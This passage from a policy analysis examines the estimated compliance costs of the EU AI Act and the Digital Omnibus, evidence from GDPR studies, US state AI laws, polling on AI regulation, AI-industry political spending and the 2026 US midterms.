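The largest saving depends on the least reliable figure, an average cost per company that was little more than a guess. The Commission multiplied the EU's 1.65 million companies with at least ten employees by 13.5%, the share that use AI, and assumed that the training duty cost each of them €1,000 a year on top of the training they would have given anyway. It had surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the act early. Of those that answered, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 8% put it above €100,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were over-represented in the survey. With an average of €200, the saving would be €45 million, and with €5,000 it would be €1.1 billion.

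The calculation of the saving from the later dates starts with a 2021 estimate of what companies would spend each year to meet the high-risk requirements and prove compliance if harmonised standards existed. The survey asked how much more this would cost without standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Counting those 40% as expecting no increase gives the Commission's average of 34%. Leaving them out gives an average of about 57% and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth and the survey had 44 responses, so only 15 or 30 companies can have answered this question.

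All these figures are for the proposal. The two changes that legislators adopted account for at most €206.5 million of the €429.5 million. The saving from the later dates ends once the standards exist, although the Commission listed it as recurring. But the Commission also left out a gain, since companies can put off the ordinary costs of compliance until December 2027, as well as the extra cost of missing standards.

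The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted only savings. Ending registration would have saved each company €100, but authorities might have had to spend more to find the unregistered systems. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 may have to pay again to adapt to the new timetable.

The European Commission conceded in the staff paper that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the existing rules cost, because most of them had not started to apply. Two days later, it told national governments in its slides that the cost was "very high" for small businesses with limited legal resources. The cost may be that high for some of them, but the Commission had not measured it.

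### The savings beside the EU economy

A saving of €429.5 million is about 0.0024% of the EU's economic output in 2024, which was about €18 trillion. It is about 0.05% of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communications industry added in 2022.

Comparing the cost with AI investment is fairer. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that compliance would cost up to €500 million, or up to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, and that verification could add another 2% to 5%. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If those applications receive the same share of investment, the high-risk rules would cost at most 1.5% of all AI investment (10% of 15%).

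The same figures imply total AI investment of about €67 billion, since €500 million is 5% of €10 billion, and €10 billion is 15% of €67 billion. Even if companies put the full €429.5 million back into AI, investment would rise by about 0.6%. That would hardly change Europe's position against the United States, although a few companies can face a heavy burden even when the average is small.

### What one high-risk system costs

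Published estimates of the cost of compliance for a single system range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand, mainly because they assume different starting points. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study the Commission ordered to support this assessment estimated the cost at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance.

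CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explains most of the difference in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The 17% figure applies to a company that doesn't already do any of the required work. Most developers already test their product's accuracy because customers expect it, so the law adds less to their costs.

The largest cost is a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission left this out of its assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff argued that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021)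 also notes that the Commission excluded some categories of cost found in its support study. The staff's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs such a system anyway, but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring software.

Two companies with the same product could therefore face very different bills in the first year, using the upper estimates.

| | Has a quality system and good practice | Starts from nothing |
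|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €7,000 | €30,000 |
| Verification | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| Setting up a quality system | – | €330,000 |
| Maintaining it | – | €71,400 |
| **Total** | **€14,500** | **€438,900** |

The second company would pay more than twice the cost of developing an average system, which is roughly €176,000 based on the support study's figures. If it sold ten high-risk products instead of one, all ten could use the same quality system, and the cost per product would fall to about €78,000. The burden is therefore heaviest on small companies with a single product, which are also the least able to pay.

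Later estimates are mostly higher than the Commission's first ones. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, for systems that product-safety and quality rules already cover, but does not name the document. Missing standards could explain part of the rise. If they raise costs by 80%, a bill of €17,500 for compliance and verification becomes €31,500. Legislators also added duties after the 2021 assessment, including staff training. Industry figures tend to include the cost of building everything from scratch. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, for example, cites a German AI industry association's estimate of €300,000 a year, most of it for certification.

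### Where the €31 billion came from

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), Mueller also predicted that the act would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small or medium-sized company up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF that generally favours light regulation of technology.

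CEPS replied that Mueller had misused its study. Mueller had apparently multiplied the 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe, but the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed were 10% of the total. A tenth of €31 billion is €3.1 billion over five years, or €620 million a year, close to the top of the Commission's own range. The €400,000 seems to be the highest set-up cost for a quality system plus one year's maintenance, so it applies only to a company that has no such system.

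Mueller replied, according to ITIF, that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. This is a fair point, because nobody knew the fraction in 2021 and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the classification in late 2025. But the fraction would have to be close to 100% to justify the €31 billion figure.

A Commission official told Tech Monitor at the time that the costs were "largely overstated". People kept using the figures after both corrections. The Parliament Magazine article, which repeats the €31 billion figure, cites sources from 2025. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives both the 17% and the €400,000 as estimates of what the act could cost, without CEPS's explanation of when they apply.

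### What happened after the GDPR

Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect competition, because the duties have not taken effect. The nearest comparison is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Economists have found that it harmed some businesses.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It estimated that the value consumers got from apps would be about a third lower in the long run. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new ones matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which of them will succeed. The study's weakness is that developers all over the world serve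 Europeans, so it had no unaffected group of apps for comparison and had to rely largely on the timing of the changes.

In a 2021 paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The number of deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. This is the best evidence that a European digital law can drive investment away, but it covers only the short run. It may also exaggerate the loss, because if an investor moved a deal from the EU to the United States, the EU lost one deal but the gap between them grew by two.

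Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, served more than 27,000 large websites. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google or Facebook, so market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

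The AI Act should have narrower effects than the GDPR, which covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, because most AI systems carry no added duties under the Act. But complying takes more work for a high-risk AI system than it did for a typical website under the GDPR, so the number of new companies could fall sharply in a field like hiring software even if the rest of the AI industry were barely affected.

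The finding on concentration supports lighter duties for small companies, but not necessarily looser rules for everyone. Large companies can benefit from complicated rules, even loose ones. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that unclear amendments and loopholes could entrench large American companies, which have more lawyers to exploit them.

### Other reasons for Europe's lag

The GDPR studies show that rules can hurt companies, but not that rules explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. Bradford, who developed the theory of the Brussels effect, argued in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that other causes matter more. Europe's single market is still divided by language and national law, so a start-up that succeeds in Portugal can't easily expand to Poland. European companies have less access to risk capital. Harsh bankruptcy laws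 punish founders who fail, and the United States has been better at attracting talented foreigners.

The timing supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook became dominant long before the GDPR, and American companies also led in AI before the AI Act's duties for foundation models began. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a Stanford University count, published before then, in 2025, of 40 American foundation models and 3 European ones. Companies may have anticipated the act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

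Britain is a useful comparison because it has no AI act. According to Stanford's figures, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. That is 24 times as much in a country with about five times the population. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, so the comparison is little help in judging the effect of privacy law. Even Draghi's report, which critics of EU rules cite most, put the EU's share of the world's venture capital funds at 5%, against 52% for the United States.

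However, regulation contributes to one of Bradford's causes, the divided single market, because countries interpret the same EU law differently. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on interviews with companies, concludes that the AI Act "itself is not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most where it overlaps with other EU laws on medical devices, machinery and finance. When the European Commission asked small and medium-sized companies about their difficulties with the act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, while 12% named a lack of resources. Clarifying the rules would help these companies without reducing what the rules require.

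Bradford's argument also covers the whole technology industry over several decades. It is a reason to doubt that cutting the AI Act would close the gap with the United States, but a particular duty in the Act could still cost more than it is worth.

### American companies under European rules

Nagrath argues that the AI Act weakens the United States against China, because American companies supply most of the AI that Europeans use and therefore carry most of the cost. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese chatbots receive 0.03%. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the act's threshold for systemic risk, 7 are American and 1 is European.

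Nagrath's strongest point is that the EU calculates fines from a company's worldwide revenue rather than its AI revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for most breaches, 3% of total revenue, would be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of that AI revenue. The maximum for banned practices, 7%, would be $19.7 billion, which is more than the AI business's annual revenue.

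A company that obeys the law pays no fine, so these fines are not the cost of compliance. Nagrath gives no measured figure for that cost, although the duties on general-purpose models had applied for more than a year. The contrast with China is also weak, because a Chinese company that sold a similar model in Europe would have the same duties. Chinese companies pay less mainly because they have so few European customers. Still, a company that cannot tell what the rules require can delay a product for fear of a huge fine.

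### The cost of differing state laws

A widely repeated claim in the United States is that a patchwork of state AI laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The figure comes from a 2022 ITIF study of privacy laws, not AI laws, by Castro, Dascoli and Diebold. They assumed that Congress would do nothing and that all 50 states would pass privacy laws, and estimated that businesses would pay $98 billion to $112 billion a year to comply with the laws of states other than their own.

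That total does not carry over to laws on the most capable models, because a privacy law can affect any shop with a customer database, while California's SB 53 applies only to frontier developers. Nagrath counts 7 American developers that had crossed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of SB 53's, so SB 53 probably covers fewer of them. Several of these companies had published safety frameworks before the law required it.

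The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends mostly on how much the laws differ. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $500 million spends $5 million complying with one state's law. If every other state copies that law almost word for word, each might add $500,000 for separate filings. If every state writes a completely different law, each adds another $5 million.

| Number of state laws | Nearly identical | Completely different |
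|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million (1.2% of revenue) | $15 million (3%) |
| 50 | $29.5 million (5.9%) | $250 million (50%) |

The companies fear the situation at the bottom right of the table, but the three states that had passed such laws by late 2026 were much closer to the top left, since New York had adopted most of California's text. The patchwork argument against these laws is therefore mainly a prediction that states will diverge. The argument is stronger against laws on hiring or lending software, which cover far more companies, many of them small, and already differ between Colorado and Connecticut.

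### Investment after the laws passed

AI companies in Europe and California raised large sums after safety laws took effect there, which is evidence against the claim that such laws drive investment away. The heads of Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML signed the July 2025 letter asking the EU for a two-year pause. The duties on general-purpose models began in August without a pause, and in September ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral, providing €1.3 billion itself. In California, Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect.

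These deals show that the laws did not make AI companies unattractive to investors, but not whether investors would have put in more without the laws. A boom this large could hide a moderate loss. The deals also involve large companies, whereas the damage found in the GDPR studies fell mostly on small ones. The evidence on relocation is also weak. The best-known case is Palantir's move from Colorado to Florida, and the company never confirmed that the AI law was the reason.

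A proper test would need a comparison group, as in the venture capital study. From December 2027, researchers could count new AI products for hiring and credit, which are high-risk, and compare them with new AI products that are not high-risk, in both Europe and the United States. If only the European high-risk products fell behind, the duties would be the likely cause. SB 53 covers too few companies for a similar test.

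### Why a small measured cost can still change policy

The measured losses come from the GDPR. The figures for AI laws are estimates that analysts made before most of the duties applied, so officials had to act on what they believed. In the two-government game, a government will weaken its law if it merely believes that investment will leave.

The belief that compliance is expensive can deter investment even when it is wrong. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had ignored "second-order" costs, meaning that small companies might not invest in AI at all because they expected high compliance costs. A founder who has read that compliance for a high-risk product costs €400,000 may never find out that it would have cost €14,500. In that case, better information would recover the lost investment without weakening the law.

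Officials also hear from some companies more than others. A company facing the €438,900 bill has a strong reason to write to its member of parliament, while one facing the €14,500 bill will probably just pay it. A politician who hears mainly from companies with large bills may sincerely believe that such bills are typical.

The EU's way of measuring success also favours cutting rules. The Commission has promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. The target counts every duty removed but not harms to people, such as the wrongful rejection of a job applicant. On this basis, even the €148,500 saved by ending registration was worth listing.

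In the European Commission's own survey, 72% of companies said a central platform with all the guidance and compliance tools in one place would help them most. The Commission could set up this platform without changing the law.

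## What voters, experiments and elections show

American officials who weakened AI laws did so against the wishes of most voters. A majority of registered voters wanted stricter rules for AI even when a pollster suggested that they might let China take the lead. But very few people choose a candidate because of AI, so until late 2026 a politician could usually ignore that majority without losing much support.

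### Support for rules and slower development

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, questioned 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Earlier polls by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) had similar results.

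| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because 16% of respondents in Pew's poll were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%.

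Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a law to slow it down, so AP-NORC's questions about the government's priorities come closer to measuring views on policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

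People could rate every aim as important, so they did not have to choose between them. If 80% care strongly about human control and 47% about competing with China, at least 33% must care strongly about the first but not the second, and at least 27% about both.

Republicans are more divided than Democrats over the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. YouGov had found a much smaller gap around the start of June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. President Trump and Speaker Johnson rejected new controls between the two polls, and some Republican voters may have followed them. But the pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish that Republican opinion changed.

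Neither party has gained much trust from public concern about AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California, where any cost of strict state rules would fall most directly on companies. Majorities put safety ahead of innovation. Californians also thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and publish a detailed plan for preventing harm. SB 53 already requires something close to this plan from large developers.

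None of these results measures support for preemption. A voter who wants strict rules might prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or might not care who makes the rules. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's order against state AI laws defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states. That claim is reasonable for states whose elected legislators had passed such laws, but to measure support for preemption, pollsters would have to ask voters about it directly and tell them whether federal rules would replace the state ones.

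### When the question mentions China

For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too or not at all important to 22%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% compared with 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% compared with 26%).

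The question did not mention China, but it came after one about whether the United States or China was more advanced (Pew Research Center, 2026), so respondents had the rivalry in mind. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), although the strongest released models were American. Believing that the country is behind should make the competitiveness argument more persuasive, yet most people still did not consider leadership very important.

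Unlike Pew, the polling firm Change Research asked people to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. In its survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority chose the rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Even when presented with this trade-off, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

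The survey is a hard test for the competitiveness argument because its question suggested that strict rules could end the country's lead. Voters who doubted that claim would have had even less reason to give up the rules. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing safety, and they had not first heard months of advertising about China.

Change Research had asked a similar question of 2,299 registered voters on 23–28 March 2025, but that version included a warning that American companies could become less competitive globally. A majority again preferred stricter rules, including a majority of Republicans. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Naming China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, but a year had also passed, during which the party's leaders had campaigned against state laws. To isolate the effect of naming China,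 a pollster would have to put each version to a random half of the same sample.

Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Like many opponents of the moratorium, they shared the goal that politicians cite when they attack AI laws, but they still wanted the laws.

### Experiments on AI's arrival date and the race

If failed forecasts turn the public against AI laws, people's support for government action should depend on when they expect advanced AI. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested something close to this in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they randomly assigned Americans to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no date. Everyone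 then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as limits on automation.

ScienceBlog reports that the dates led the 2,440 participants to expect automation slightly earlier but barely changed their support for policy responses. The 2060 date caused more worry about job losses than the nearer dates, perhaps because people found a breakthrough within two years too hard to believe.

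With four groups of 610, the experiment would have had trouble detecting a change in support of less than about six percentage points, so it can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. It also dealt with jobs rather than catastrophes, and its participants had not yet seen a forecast fail. People who ignore a distant date may still lose trust in an expert whose predicted date has passed. Still, Menon and Zhang's results give little support to the idea that public backing for AI rules rises and falls with the expected date of AGI.

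The research centre GovAI (2019) reported that Americans put a 54% chance on high-level machine intelligence, a concept close to AGI, being developed within ten years. That period runs until about 2028, so the public's forecast had not failed by late 2026.

The same report includes work on messages about an arms race with China, which concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. If so, telling people that a race is dangerous may not be enough to win their support for restraint, because they also need to know what restraint would sacrifice and what it would prevent. Politicians who cite China have an easier task because their message is simple.

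*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies public support for AI regulation through a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China. In a conjoint experiment, people compare or rate policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to support. The paper's survey data also show that people who considered AI a high risk, and people who knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

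Failed forecasts could still weaken support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous. But the link between perceived risk and support is a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be more inclined to believe that AI is dangerous.

None of these experiments tested the competitiveness argument against the failed-forecast argument. A suitable experiment would describe one real law, such as SB 53, to everyone and divide them at random into four groups:

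- One group reads only the description.
- One also reads that the law will help Chinese companies overtake American ones.
- One also reads that experts predicted AGI by a date that has passed, so the law addresses a danger that never came.
- One reads both arguments.

Everyone then says whether to keep, delay or repeal the law. If 65% of the first group wanted to keep it, compared with 57% of those who read about China and 62% of those who read about the failed forecast, the China argument would have lowered support by five points more than the forecast argument. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total, to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

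Researchers could double the sample and describe a law on hiring software to the added half. The failed-forecast argument should reduce support for that law only slightly. Running the experiment on legislators or their staff would be harder but more useful, since they are the people who weaken laws.

### The money on each side

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* also names the investor Joe Lonsdale as a donor.

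The group Leading the Future aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI and supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Its opponents include Public First, a network of pro-safety groups that Anthropic helps fund.

| Group | Aim | Sums reported by mid-October 2026 |
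|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Discourage AI regulation | $28.4 million spent; more than $20 million in hand |
| Public First | Elect supporters of AI safety rules | $3 million in its latest gift to a group backing Scott Wiener |
| Tomorrow Together | Elect supporters of AI safety rules | $4 million in announced spending |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat Leading the Future's candidates | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against those candidates |

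Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The table omits the safety groups' total spending, so it can't show which side spent more over the whole campaign. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure opposition to AI laws either.

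Leading the Future's largest known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group spent $8.2 million against him, about 29% of its spending by mid-October. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Nine candidates ran, so the money may not have decided the result. Lasher has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the group did not get a nominee who opposes regulation.

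The advertising may still have achieved some of its purpose. A legislator in another state who hears that sponsoring an AI bill could attract $8 million in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor one. The advertising can have this effect without changing anyone's opinion of AI, and the effect would not appear in any poll.

By October the threat was weaker. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and Conway reportedly regretted giving. The group even spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Sledge (2026) also found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Hashim and Irwin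 clearly sympathise with the safety side, but their donation and spending figures come from official filings.

Lobbying in the European Union is harder to trace to a particular law. Organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their yearly spending in the Transparency Register, but they give one figure for all EU business. A technology company's entry doesn't separate spending on the AI Omnibus from spending on privacy, competition or copyright. The changes lobbyists requested are therefore a better guide to their influence than their budgets, though still an imperfect one. Legislators adopted the fixed dates that CCIA wanted, for example, but they may have had their own reasons.

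### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats, according to the Associated Press count cited in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

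Even with these large majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. To override a Trump veto, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and, if Democrats held 256 House seats, 34 in the House.

According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it took part in, in South Carolina, while pro-safety groups did well. However, Democrats won almost everywhere, including in states such as Kansas and Texas that had long seemed out of reach, so any group that mainly supported Democrats would have done well, whatever its message on AI.

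Before the vote, industry groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found some truth on both sides of the dispute. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% who named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

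A small group can still matter in a close race. If AI is the main issue for 1% of voters and 80% of them back the candidate who favors stricter rules, that candidate's margin is 0.6 points better than if the group had split evenly. That would decide a race won by half a point, but few of the seats in a majority of this size can have been that close.

Campaigns treated AI as more important than these polls suggest. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. The party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key races. Some Republicans attacked Democrats over links to data centres. Campaigns pay to test their messages, so this is reasonable evidence that mentioning AI helped to persuade people. But many of the advertisements were about electricity bills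 and tax breaks rather than safety.

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right if AI mainly affected votes through other issues. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably contributed to worries about the economy, corruption and the power of the rich.

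*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres, and voters decided against the data centres in all but one. Some of these places gave up investment to stop construction, so the promise of local growth did not persuade them. But a data centre brings noise and higher electricity demand to a particular town, so residents can easily see the benefit of blocking it, while the benefit of a law against a future AI catastrophe is much less visible.

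Representative Lori Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the result was a mandate for AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan has a bill to promote, and the polls on voters' most important issues don't support her claim that they voted for guardrails in particular. The claim may still influence Congress if enough members believe it.

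### How unpopular measures still advance

Legislators risk little by opposing a majority that votes on other issues. Suppose 70% of voters in a district want strict AI rules, but only 1% would change their vote over them. A legislator who opposes the rules would then lose at most 1% of the vote. If supporting them could bring $8 million in hostile advertising, opposing them may look safer.

The companies also have more reason to act than any individual voter. If a rule costs five developers $20 million a year each and prevents $1 billion a year in harm, its benefit is ten times its cost, but that benefit is only about $4 for each American adult. Each developer can justify hiring lobbyists to fight the rule, while hardly anyone will call a representative over $4, so the rule's opponents are better organised than the people it helps.

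Politicians can reduce the risk further by choosing a procedure that few people follow, such as the White House's memo on Utah's bill or South Korea's deferral of fines. The same approach failed in Congress, where opponents noticed both attempts to add preemption to larger bills and the Senate removed the first by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium was unusually difficult to pass quietly because its opponents were organised and had as much reason to act as the companies did. State officials stood to lose powers, and campaigners for children and artists had specific protections to defend.

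Safety groups have since copied the industry's methods. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes politics as assembling voters who feel intensely about an issue, even if they are few. Some of the money supporting AI rules also comes from Anthropic, a company those rules would cover. The contest over AI laws is therefore partly between AI companies, and public opinion may matter most by determining which of them can persuade voters more easily.

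In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected supporters of preemption to make one last push in 2026 and advised anyone who wanted an AI law to prepare for the period just after the midterms, before the next primaries. The election made that period more favourable to supporters of regulation. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) judged that the result had upset Republican plans to override state AI laws. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies handle AI and how companies test their models. Such scrutiny would make it harder for agencies and companies to weaken safeguards unnoticed.

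Hashim goes further and predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. That seems optimistic, since the bill would need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Democrats may also split, as Irwin and colleagues expect, because the party's new members range widely in their politics and have no common position on AI. But if Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, so deadlock now hurts supporters of preemption most.
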